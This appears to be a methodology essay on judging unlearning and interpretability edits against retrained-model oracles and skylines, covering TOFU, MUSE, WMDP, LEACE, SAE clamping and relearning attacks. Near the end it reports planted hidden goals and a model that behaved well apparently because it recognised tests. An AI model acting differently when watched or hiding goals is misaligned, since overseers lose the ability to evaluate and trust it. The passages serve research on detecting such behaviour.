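In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned a language model on all 200, then tested how well unlearning methods could remove 2, 10 or 20 of them. The reference is the same starting model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. Because the authors are fictitious, this model cannot have learned about the removed ones from other training data.

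Their main measure for the forget set is the truth ratio, which is the average probability of five wrong answers to a question divided by the probability of a paraphrased right answer, adjusted for length. If the wrong answers average 0.2 and the right one gets 0.8, the ratio is 0.25, so the model probably knows the answer. "Forget quality" is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing the distributions of truth ratios in the edited and retrained models. A high p-value means that the test finds no clear difference between them. For everything else, they combine nine scores on the remaining authors, real authors and world facts into one number called "model utility".

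None of the four methods tested got a p-value above 0.05 when removing two authors, even with extra training. With more authors to remove, some models reached high forget quality but had become unusable.

A p-value is not a distance, though. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives an approximation for n questions, where D is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

forget quality ≈ 2 exp(−n·D²)

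With D fixed at 0.2, forget quality is about 0.40 when the model is made to forget two authors (40 questions), 0.0007 for ten and 0.0000002 for twenty, even though the edited model is equally far from the retrained one in all three cases. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) reports that forget quality is highly sensitive and that its values are often too low for clear comparisons, and moves it to an appendix. Reporting D instead would avoid most of this problem.

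Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, used real text instead of invented authors. For one of their two tests, they fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on BBC articles published after the model's release, and built the retrained model by leaving out the articles in the forget set. They measured how closely the model continued those articles word for word and how well it answered questions about them, using word overlap with the right text. They also tested whether an attacker could tell that the articles had been in the training data. If AUC is the attacker's success at separating forgotten articles from ones that no model had seen, then

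privacy leakage = [AUC(edited) − AUC(retrained)] / AUC(retrained)

An AUC near 0.5 means the attacker does no better than guessing. An AUC near either 0 or 1 means the attacker can separate the articles almost perfectly.

| | Word for word | Questions on forgotten articles | Privacy leakage | Questions on other articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
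| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
| The same, plus training on other articles | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
| The same, plus a penalty for changing on other articles | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1% | 44.8 |

Gradient ascent trains the model to make the forgotten articles less likely. Used alone, it brings the score on those articles to zero. The retrained model scores 33.1, so the edit leaves the model further from it than before, when the gap was 30.8 points. The zero would look like a complete success if lower scores were considered better. S is 2.07, and the model also scores zero on other articles, which shows that it has stopped working.

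Adding training on the other articles gives a score of 31.0, just 2.1 points from the target. But the model has lost half its score on the other articles, and it now assigns the forgotten ones such low probability that they stand out. Reporting only the 31.0 would make the result look nearly perfect. The retrained model's AUC was 0.47, so a leakage of 108.1% means an AUC of about 0.98. In the last row, the AUC is about 0.02 because the model still assigns the forgotten articles high probability.

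Lee, Huang and colleagues write that an ideal edited model should match the retrained one on any measure, yet they treat lower scores as better in the first two columns. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, have a similar problem. They put TOFU, MUSE and a third benchmark into one framework and ranked eight methods on TOFU by the harmonic mean of three scores:

| | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
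|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set, forgets far more than the retrained model does, so its privacy score drops sharply. SimNPO, a newer training method, forgets almost exactly as much as the retrained model does. But a method can still raise its overall score by forgetting too much. If RMU had forgotten only as much as the retrained model and its other scores had stayed the same, its overall score would have fallen from 0.52 to 0.44.

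Dorna and colleagues gave every method 27 tuning trials but did not tune on the privacy scores, because computing those scores requires a retrained model that a developer wouldn't have.

The retrained model remains the standard reference in this field. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (November 2026) still compares rival methods with the original and retrained models on TOFU and MUSE. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) extends the comparison to models that also process images. Its retrained model scores higher than the unedited one on one general test (24 against 16) and lower on another (44 against 52). Forgetting is unlikely to explain changes in both directions, so some of this is probably noise from training or from the tests. Researchers with the resources should train the reference twice with different random seeds, because the distance between the two retrained models shows how close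 an edit can reasonably get.

### Removing a topic with SAE latents

Most SAE-based removal work has no retrained model to compare with. It often uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The tested models are ordinary language models that learned this material during their original training, so producing a retrained model would require finding and removing all of that material and repeating the whole training run.

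*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes the usual approach, which Farrell and colleagues introduced in 2024. They found latents that were often active on hazardous biology texts but rarely on harmless ones, and clamped each one to a negative value whenever it became active. Their reference was RMU, which trains the model to produce scrambled activations on hazardous text and ordinary ones elsewhere. RMU generally did better. The 2025 paper changes the clamping rule and reports that its version preserves harmless knowledge better than both RMU and the original clamping method.

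Comparing editing methods can show which does better, but it can't show that an edited model resembles one that never learned the hazardous material. Guessing gets 25% on four-choice questions, but a model that knows ordinary biology would probably do better, and nobody knows by how much. So 25% may be too low a score for an edited model, and 35% may be exactly right.

Zhu and colleagues compare their SAE with other SAEs on SAEBench's unlearning score, which has the same limitation. In a separate safety test, they compare it with a direction built from labelled examples, much like a same-edit skyline. On Qwen3-4B, steering with their SAE at layer 18 raised the score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 17.0 to 81.3, while the labelled direction reached 80.6. General knowledge, measured by the exam-style test MMLU, fell from 77.3 to 75.9 with the SAE and 75.8 with the labelled direction.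 In the other three combinations of model and layer, the labelled direction did better on HarmBench, by at most one point. So labels would have added very little here. But a model can do well on HarmBench by refusing to answer, so these scores don't show whether it lost any knowledge.

*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (September 2026) and *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (November 2026) continue the work on SAE-based removal. Running such edits on TOFU would provide a retrained reference with little extra work. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) does this for a different kind of edit, guided by the model's activations on 20 fictitious authors. However, its scores for competing methods come from an earlier paper, and it reports a single run, so a small lead could be due to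 the random seed.

### What linear erasure guarantees

Some concepts can't have a retrained reference, because removing gender or parts of speech from a body of text wouldn't leave ordinary text to train on. A same-edit skyline is more practical for these concepts, and linear erasure has an unusually exact one.

Erasure relies on the converse of the theorem used for supervised dictionaries. *LEACE* (2023) proves that if the class averages are equal, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess under the usual (convex) measures of loss. This is because a linear classifier's average output on a class is its output at that class's average, so equal averages give every class the same average output.

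LEACE makes the averages equal in three steps:

1. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction.
2. Remove the directions that are correlated with the concept.
3. Undo the rescaling.

The oracle version instead predicts each activation from its true label and subtracts the part that the label explains.

Extending a four-point example from *LEACE* shows when the labels help. Each activation has two numbers. The first is 1 or −1, the label is independently 1 or −1, and the second number is the first plus the label. The last three columns show what happens to the second number.

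| First number | Second number | Label | LEACE using both numbers | LEACE using only the second | Oracle using only the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average squared change | | | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With both numbers, LEACE can compute the label by subtracting the first from the second, so the oracle has no advantage. If LEACE has only the second number, it has to erase everything, while the oracle can still move the two zeros in opposite directions because it has access to their labels.

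For a concept with two classes, the formulas for the two methods imply a simple rule:

oracle's average squared change / LEACE's average squared change = R²

Here R² is the fraction of the label's variance that a linear prediction from the activations explains. If R² is 0.95, seeing every label makes the edit only 5% smaller, so there is almost no reason to look for a better linear eraser. If R² is 0.3, seeing every label makes the edit 70% smaller, but an eraser without labels may be unable to get any closer to that size.

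The oracle version leaves traces of the label, so EleutherAI suspects that it is most useful on a model with fixed weights, which can't adapt to those traces. Tests that use it as an upper bound should also keep the weights fixed.

A guarantee about linear classifiers does not guarantee how the model will behave. In one experiment, *LEACE* removed gender from the representations that BERT, an older language model, computes for the biographies in *Bias in Bios*. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. After the researchers refitted the classifier on the edited representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers predicting gender over the whole dataset, not error rates within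 each profession.

The size of the edit also affects what researchers conclude from it. Erasing parts of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An older method that also blocks linear classifiers, but changes the activations more, raised it to 3.24. Erasing random directions had no visible effect. Researchers using only the older method would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

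### Matching outputs without removing knowledge

An edit can match the retrained model on every question in a benchmark and still leave the knowledge in the weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and an oracle of the same design on the English alone. Then they trained two student models to copy the oracle's predictions on both languages. One student started from the bilingual model and the other from random weights.

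Both students made nearly the same predictions as the oracle. The researchers then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, using ten learning rates and recording whichever worked best for an attacker. The student that started from the bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the oracle, while the one that started from random weights learned at about the oracle's speed. The same happened when the researchers made a 300-million-parameter model forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

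The first student is effectively a same-edit skyline for any method that fine-tunes a model's outputs. It could copy the oracle's predictions, which no developer would have, and it still failed. Tuning such methods better is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

Ordinary tests don't detect when a model can quickly relearn an erased skill. One standard method cut a model's accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%. But the model quickly relearned how to multiply and divide.

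Relearning needs a retrained reference too, because any model can learn Korean if someone teaches it enough. Dorna and colleagues use a ratio:

r = (retrained model's gain from relearning) / (edited model's gain from the same relearning)

If the retrained model gains 0.2 and the edited model gains 0.4, then r is 0.5, and the edited model probably still had some of the knowledge. In tests on TOFU, with values above 1 counted as 1, r averaged 0.48 when knowledge was measured by word overlap but 0.98 when it was measured by the probability of a paraphrased answer, so the choice of measure can almost completely hide the remaining knowledge.

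How much this matters depends on who has the weights. If a company clamps latents while running a model on its own servers, users see only the outputs. If it releases the weights, anyone can switch off the clamping and recover the knowledge without retraining the model.

### When nobody can afford to retrain

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes retraining modern language models as computationally infeasible, which leaves researchers with proxies. TOFU and MUSE avoid full retraining by adding the forget set in a short fine-tuning run, so researchers only need to repeat that run to build the reference.

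Saving compute this way makes the test less realistic. Maini and colleagues designed TOFU to model the case of a private person mentioned on a single web page, and it does that reasonably well. Hazardous biology is spread over many documents that also teach ordinary biology, and a model learns it throughout training. It may be much harder to remove, so a good score on TOFU is weak evidence that a method can remove it.

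Lee, Foote and colleagues avoid this objection by training their small models from scratch, but half of the language model's training data was Korean. Few real topics make up so much of the data or separate so cleanly from the rest. They also used these models to develop a method called UNDO, which suppresses the unwanted ability, partly scrambles the weights with random noise, and then trains the damaged model to copy the suppressed one. They score UNDO by how much of the gap between suppression alone and the retrained model it closes. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the retrained model's resistance to relearning with 60% to 80% of the computing that retraining required.

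On WMDP, the researchers used Gemma-2-2B and compared UNDO only with rival methods, so the claim that UNDO can match a retrained model rests on the small models. UNDO slowed relearning on WMDP, but it also lowered the MMLU score by an average of 4.88%, and some rivals offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they trained too little after adding the noise, using text equal to just 0.015% of the original training data.

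Small reference models can also show which low-compute measures to trust on models that nobody can retrain. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on data that included facts about 20 TOFU authors and 30 on data that did not, then checked how well each measure told the two groups apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the truth ratio scored 0.95 and simple word overlap 0.79. Extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer a model must be given to complete the rest, scored 0.92 and was more robust to relearning than the truth ratio. All 60 models had about a billion parameters, so the ranking might differ for much larger models.

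## Checking the reference and wording the claim

A task oracle or skyline that is too weak makes an edit look better than it is. Researchers can't detect this from the edit's score alone, so they need to test the reference before reporting a share of the headroom. Four faults are common, and each has its own symptom.

| Fault | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data or tuning | The oracle's score is still rising with more labels or more tuning | Add labels until the score levels off, or estimate where it would level off |
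| Poor search for the best edit | Random or human choices beat the skyline | Score whole sets of latents, with the human choice among the candidates |
| Mismatch between training and test data | The oracle does much better on held-out examples from its own training source than on the test set | Train the oracle on part of the test source and score it on the rest |
| A metric the oracle never optimised | The edit beats the oracle on the reported score but not on the oracle's own objective | Tune the oracle for the reported score |

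To check for too little data, researchers can train the oracle on half the labels and then on all of them. If the score has not levelled off, neuroscience offers a way to estimate how far it would rise. One of the noise-ceiling estimators that Maier and colleagues analyse predicts one brain recording from n others, repeats this for several values of n, and fits the curve

score(n) = limit × (1 − e^(−n/τ))

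where τ sets how quickly the curve flattens.

The same curve can describe an oracle's gain over the unedited model, assuming that an oracle with no labels would gain nothing. If doubling the labels multiplies the gain by 1 + x, the limit is the gain before doubling divided by 1 − x. In an invented example, the oracle gains 20 points with 500 labels and 28 with 1,000, so x is 0.4 and the limit is 33.3 points. An edit that gains 21 points recovers 0.75 of the headroom measured with 1,000 labels, but only 0.63 of the estimated limit. Any two points of this kind fit the curve, so testing it requires a third. The curve predicts a gain of 32.5 points with 2,000 labels. If the oracle gains more, the true limit is probably higher than estimated.

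An oracle should get at least as much tuning as the edit. For each floor and ceiling, Garg fits four kinds of predictor, picks the best on one set of examples, and scores it once on another set.

A poor search is probably the most common fault in skylines. In SHIFT, human choices seemed to beat the skyline on the worst group. If the search starts from the human choice and accepts only improvements, the skyline can't do worse than that choice on the labels used for the search. Sometimes researchers can try every option. SHIFT's skyline on Gemma kept 3 of 46 latents, and there are only 15,180 such sets. (On Pythia, which kept 12 of 67, there are about six trillion.) The best of the 15,180 sets will score well partly by luck, so it needs a final score on fresh examples.

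*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) gives an example of mismatched data. Language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another tend to answer yes when the two share many words. Researchers measure this with pairs that share many words but where the answer is no. RoBERTa-large, an older language model, was right on 93.6% of such pairs from the dataset it was trained on, but on only 56.2% of those in a purpose-built test set called HANS. Judging the HANS pairs also requires understanding grammar that is rare in the training data, such as the passive voice. An oracle trained on the ordinary data could therefore do badly on HANS even if it had stopped relying on shared words.

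The opposite mistake is to include the answers in the reference's inputs. When Garg estimated a ceiling for single-cell data, the target had to be calculated from the cells themselves. Garg calculated it from half the cells and used the other half as inputs, so that repeating the calculation on the same cells could not inflate the ceiling.

The last fault explains how a program in Alzahrani's simulated market could recover 121% of the gap. The oracle traded off average return against variance, while the program also limited the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes, and Alzahrani scored both on a third measure. Researchers who report worst-group accuracy should therefore use that measure to choose the oracle's settings and stopping point.

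A reference that passes these tests is strong, but it is not a proven upper bound. Yu and colleagues word this well, describing the gains from their ground-truth decisions as "conditional headroom" and adding that these gains are not "a model-independent upper bound".

### When removing a feature lowers accuracy

Some oracles are defined by removal, such as a classifier trained on text with every sign of gender deleted. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that a model without the spurious feature may not be the best one possible, even when the feature adds no information and removing it damages nothing else.

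Their simplest example has two real features, z₁ and z₂, and a spurious feature s that depends on them:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂

s = z₁ + αz₂

The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit this example. Training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent does in linear models of this kind.

1. Without s, the model must put a weight of 2 on z₁. It has seen nothing about z₂, so it predicts 2z₁.
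2. With s, it can split the weight between z₁ and s. Two weights of 1 have a smaller sum of squares than a single weight of 2 (2 against 4), so it predicts z₁ + s.
3. Substituting for s turns this into 2z₁ + αz₂.

The model with s gives z₂ a weight of α, and the model without s gives it 0. The right weight is 2, so removing s makes the predictions worse whenever α is between 0 and 4. For example, if α = 1 and a test example has z₁ = z₂ = 1, the right answer is 4. The model with s predicts 3 and the model without it predicts 2. If α = −1, the model with s predicts 1 on the same example, so removing s helps.

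Khani and Liang prove that balancing the training data so that s no longer predicts y doesn't solve the problem. With at least four real features and fewer training examples than features, removing s can raise or lower the error even when s and y are independent in both the training and test data.

The reason is that the weight on s also depends on the real features. In the simple case where no two training examples overlap in their real features, this weight is proportional to the sum, over the examples, of

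s × y / (z₁² + z₂² + …)

Suppose four examples cover every combination of s = ±1 and y = ±1. The products s × y are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which sum to zero. If the first example's real features are twice as large as those of the others, its term shrinks to 1/4 and the sum becomes −0.75. The model then uses s even though the data are balanced.

Khani and Liang also ran experiments with neural networks and other ordinary classifiers, though on unbalanced data. In one, each input was a pair of handwritten digits with the label of the right-hand one, and the task was to name the left-hand one. The two digits matched 90% of the time. The table compares networks trained on 1,000 examples with and without the label. The last row uses whichever label is worst for each image.

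| Accuracy (%) | With the label | Without it | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 92.7 | 92.1 | −0.6 |
| Digits match | 96.6 | 94.8 | −1.8 |
| Digits differ | 53.4 | 64.1 | 10.7 |
| Worst label for each image | 47.3 | 92.1 | 44.8 |

If the network without the label were the oracle, the headroom could be anything from −1.8 to 44.8 points, depending on the images and the score. A removal oracle is therefore a poor reference for average accuracy, but a good one for a claim that the model no longer depends on the feature. Khani and Liang prove that, in their linear setting, removal always helps on the worst-case measure. An edit that beats a removal oracle on average accuracy may have kept part of the spurious feature, so researchers should also change the feature at test time and see whether the model's answers change.

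The lost accuracy is partly due to too little data, because the difference between the two networks shrank as the training set grew. Khani and Liang also used the network with the label to label 50,000 further images, then used those and the original 1,000 to train a network without the label. This network reached 92.7% accuracy, so a removal oracle can be improved without new human labels.

More data won't help a removal oracle if the task needs the removed feature. For example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts a statement that the differential adds up over time, but nobody can tell that once "not" is deleted. Joshi and colleagues call such features necessary but not sufficient, and report that removing them from a model's representations significantly hurts performance. Before building a removal oracle, researchers should ask whether a person could do the task without the feature.

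### Cases without labels

A more general objection is that an oracle needs labelled test cases, and interpretability-based edits are least useful where those are available. Sam Marks, who also worked on SHIFT, argues in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* that interpretability is unlikely to beat ordinary training on any problem that people can easily observe in a model's behaviour. It has a better chance where something prevents people from collecting or judging the right data. One example is a set of chest X-rays in which every pneumonia case comes from one hospital and every healthy case from another. A harder example is a model that behaves well until it is certain it can get away with causing harm.

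Researchers can withhold the labels while choosing the edit, as in SHIFT, and use them only to score the result. They can also create the problem in the model themselves. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) cites an experiment in which one group trained a hidden goal into a model and another group tried to find it without being told what it was.

This reply works for the X-rays, where only the labels are missing. It is weaker for the model waiting for its chance, because a planted goal may be easier to find than one that develops by itself. The Google DeepMind team also warn against tuning too closely to a stand-in task. A lie detector that only detects a model openly planning to lie could score very well on that task and still miss real deception.

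No oracle is possible for one of their examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction that represented this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nobody has labels showing what the model would have done if it had believed the tests were real, so S is undefined. The Google DeepMind team say that ruling out side effects of the edit is a core difficulty in such work. Random vectors of the same size would be a useful control, and good scores on labelled tasks would be indirect support at best.

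### Oracles that no edit can match

An oracle may use information that no usable edit could have, which can make good work look poor by comparison. For example, the emotion-labelling policy of Wen and colleagues looked poor next to an oracle that had access to the outcomes.

The best reply is to report the oracle alongside a second reference that uses only the information the method has. Wen and colleagues caution that they fitted even their limited reference to the test outcomes, so a policy that has to be set before the outcomes are known might not be able to match it.

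A higher S also doesn't necessarily mean that an edit is more useful. An edit that gains 10 of a possible 40 points has an S of 0.25, while one that gains 3 of a possible 4 has an S of 0.75, but the first may matter much more to the people affected.

The objection still means that a low S against an oracle that sees the outcomes is not evidence that the edit is bad, and that a large oracle gain is not evidence that a better edit exists. Xu and colleagues say of their own results that a large oracle gain with a weak usable gain means the research problem is still unsolved, not that the method is ready.

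### Understanding as the goal

Some researchers want interpretability to explain how models work, whether or not it improves a score. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh describes two scoreboards, one for understanding and one for changing behaviour, and argues that the second tends to take over when researchers try to keep both. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, but the results are compared with methods that skip that work, so the research that survives is whatever beat the baseline, even if other work taught people more.

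Leo Gao argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that understanding a model can distinguish between explanations that fit its behaviour equally well. Gao also argues that understanding can show why a safety method works, which makes it easier to tell whether the method will keep working on future models.

The Google DeepMind team reply that tasks can also test understanding. For example, if a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging progress by how well the SAEs reconstructed activations with few latents, and now think they learned far more from tests on specific tasks. Gao's preferred tests also use a reference. In one, researchers replace a model's activations with those predicted from a written explanation and check whether performance drops,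 so the unmodified model's performance is the upper bound. Gao reports that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers still need weaker ones.

Other researchers are also putting more weight on practical results. Barez, Haklay and colleagues argue in a position paper that the field should judge its work by whether it enables concrete decisions and interventions. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey reported that Anthropic's team had shifted from trying to fully understand models to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. But that work includes investigating incidents, which often requires finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and an accuracy score can't show that.

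So the objection is right that S shouldn't be used to judge interpretability research as a whole, but it doesn't rule out using S to judge an edit meant to fix a model. If a baseline matches an edit, the edit was unnecessary, but the explanation behind it may still be correct. An edit can also recover all of the headroom even if people have misunderstood half of the latents it removes. An edit's performance supports the explanation only when the edit clearly beats every serious baseline. *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, an earlier post by Marks, argues that solving a problem nobody else can solve is evidence that the insight is real, and beating every serious baseline is a modest version of that evidence.

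### What to report

The table is a template for reporting an edit and its references, filled in with an invented result. In this example, a hospital's classifier sorts patients' messages into urgent and routine. Most urgent messages in its training data came from older patients, so it relies on signs of age. The unedited classifier scores 64% on 2,000 test messages balanced by age and urgency.

| | Word deletion | *The edit* | Same-edit skyline | Task oracle |
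|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Delete ages and words like "retired", then retrain | Ablate 20 latents that a reader linked to age | Ablate 20 latents picked by a search | Train a new classifier |
| Information used | A suspicion about age | The same, plus texts on which 80 latents are active | The same 80 latents, plus balanced labels | Balanced labels |
| Labels used | 10,000 biased | 10,000 biased | 10,000 biased, 1,000 balanced | 4,000 balanced |
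| Search effort | One word list | One reader, one attempt | 3,000 sets of latents | 20 training settings |
| Target score (accuracy on balanced messages) | 76% | 82% | 84% | 90% |
| Side effects (change in accuracy on ordinary messages) | −1 point | −3 points | −2 points | −2 points |
| S, with 95% interval | 0.46 (0.37 to 0.55) | 0.69 (0.61 to 0.77) | 0.77 (0.69 to 0.84) | 1 |
| Seeds | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

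Labels used for tuning belong in the third row even if no training step used them. If the researchers had picked the number of latents by its score on balanced messages, the edit would have used privileged information.

The intervals here account only for the choice of test messages and treat the errors as independent. Real reports should use a paired bootstrap and also give the spread between seeds.

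As a side effect, an edited model can rely more on another spurious feature. Khani and Liang trained networks to tell whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, giving them earrings and hair colour as extra inputs. When they removed hair colour, accuracy on people wearing earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%, because the network relied more on the earrings. The invented researchers should also check whether their edited classifier now relies more on another feature, such as message length.

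### Matching the claim to the results

| Pattern of results | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Above the baselines and near the oracle | Interpreting the model helped on this task, and the privileged labels would have added little |
| Near the oracle, but a baseline matches it | The edit works, but this task gave no reason to interpret the model |
| Above the baselines, with much headroom left | Interpreting the model helped, but the edit does not replace the labels |
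| Little headroom | This test cannot show how good the edit is |
| Above the oracle | The edit beat this particular reference, which is not an upper bound |

"Near" should describe the whole interval for S, not just the point estimate. For example, an edit with an S of 0.95 and an interval from 0.4 to 1.5 is compatible with several of these patterns.

When a baseline matches the edit, the researchers may still have found a problem that nobody knew to look for, but they need separate evidence for that.

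Little headroom can mean that the model had almost nothing to fix, that the oracle is weak, or that the oracle could take too few kinds of action. The four tests above help distinguish these cases, and they are also the right tests to run when an edit beats its oracle. If the oracle passes them and the edit still beats it on fresh examples, the edit becomes the new reference for later work.

Alzahrani suggests recording each claim with its evidence, a verdict and the boundary within which it holds. The verdict is "supported", "unsupported", "unresolved" or "not evaluated". "Unresolved" means the experiment can't distinguish between the explanations, so it is not a weaker kind of "supported".

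The invented result fits the third pattern, and its claims would look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edit beats word deletion | 6 points better, with an interval from 3.5 to 8.5 | Supported | One classifier and one word list |
| The edit can replace balanced labels | The oracle is 8 points better, and the interval for S ends at 0.77 | Unsupported | An oracle with 4,000 labels |
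| Better choices of latents would help | The skyline is 2 points better, with an interval from −0.3 to 4.3 | Unresolved | Sets of 20 from the same 80 latents |
| The method finds features nobody suspects | The reader already suspected age | Not evaluated | |

The researchers could fairly write that ablating 20 latents raised accuracy on balanced messages from 64% to 82%, six points more than deleting words did, and closed about 70% of the gap to a classifier trained on 4,000 balanced labels. They should add that accuracy on ordinary messages fell by three points, since a hospital receives far more of those.
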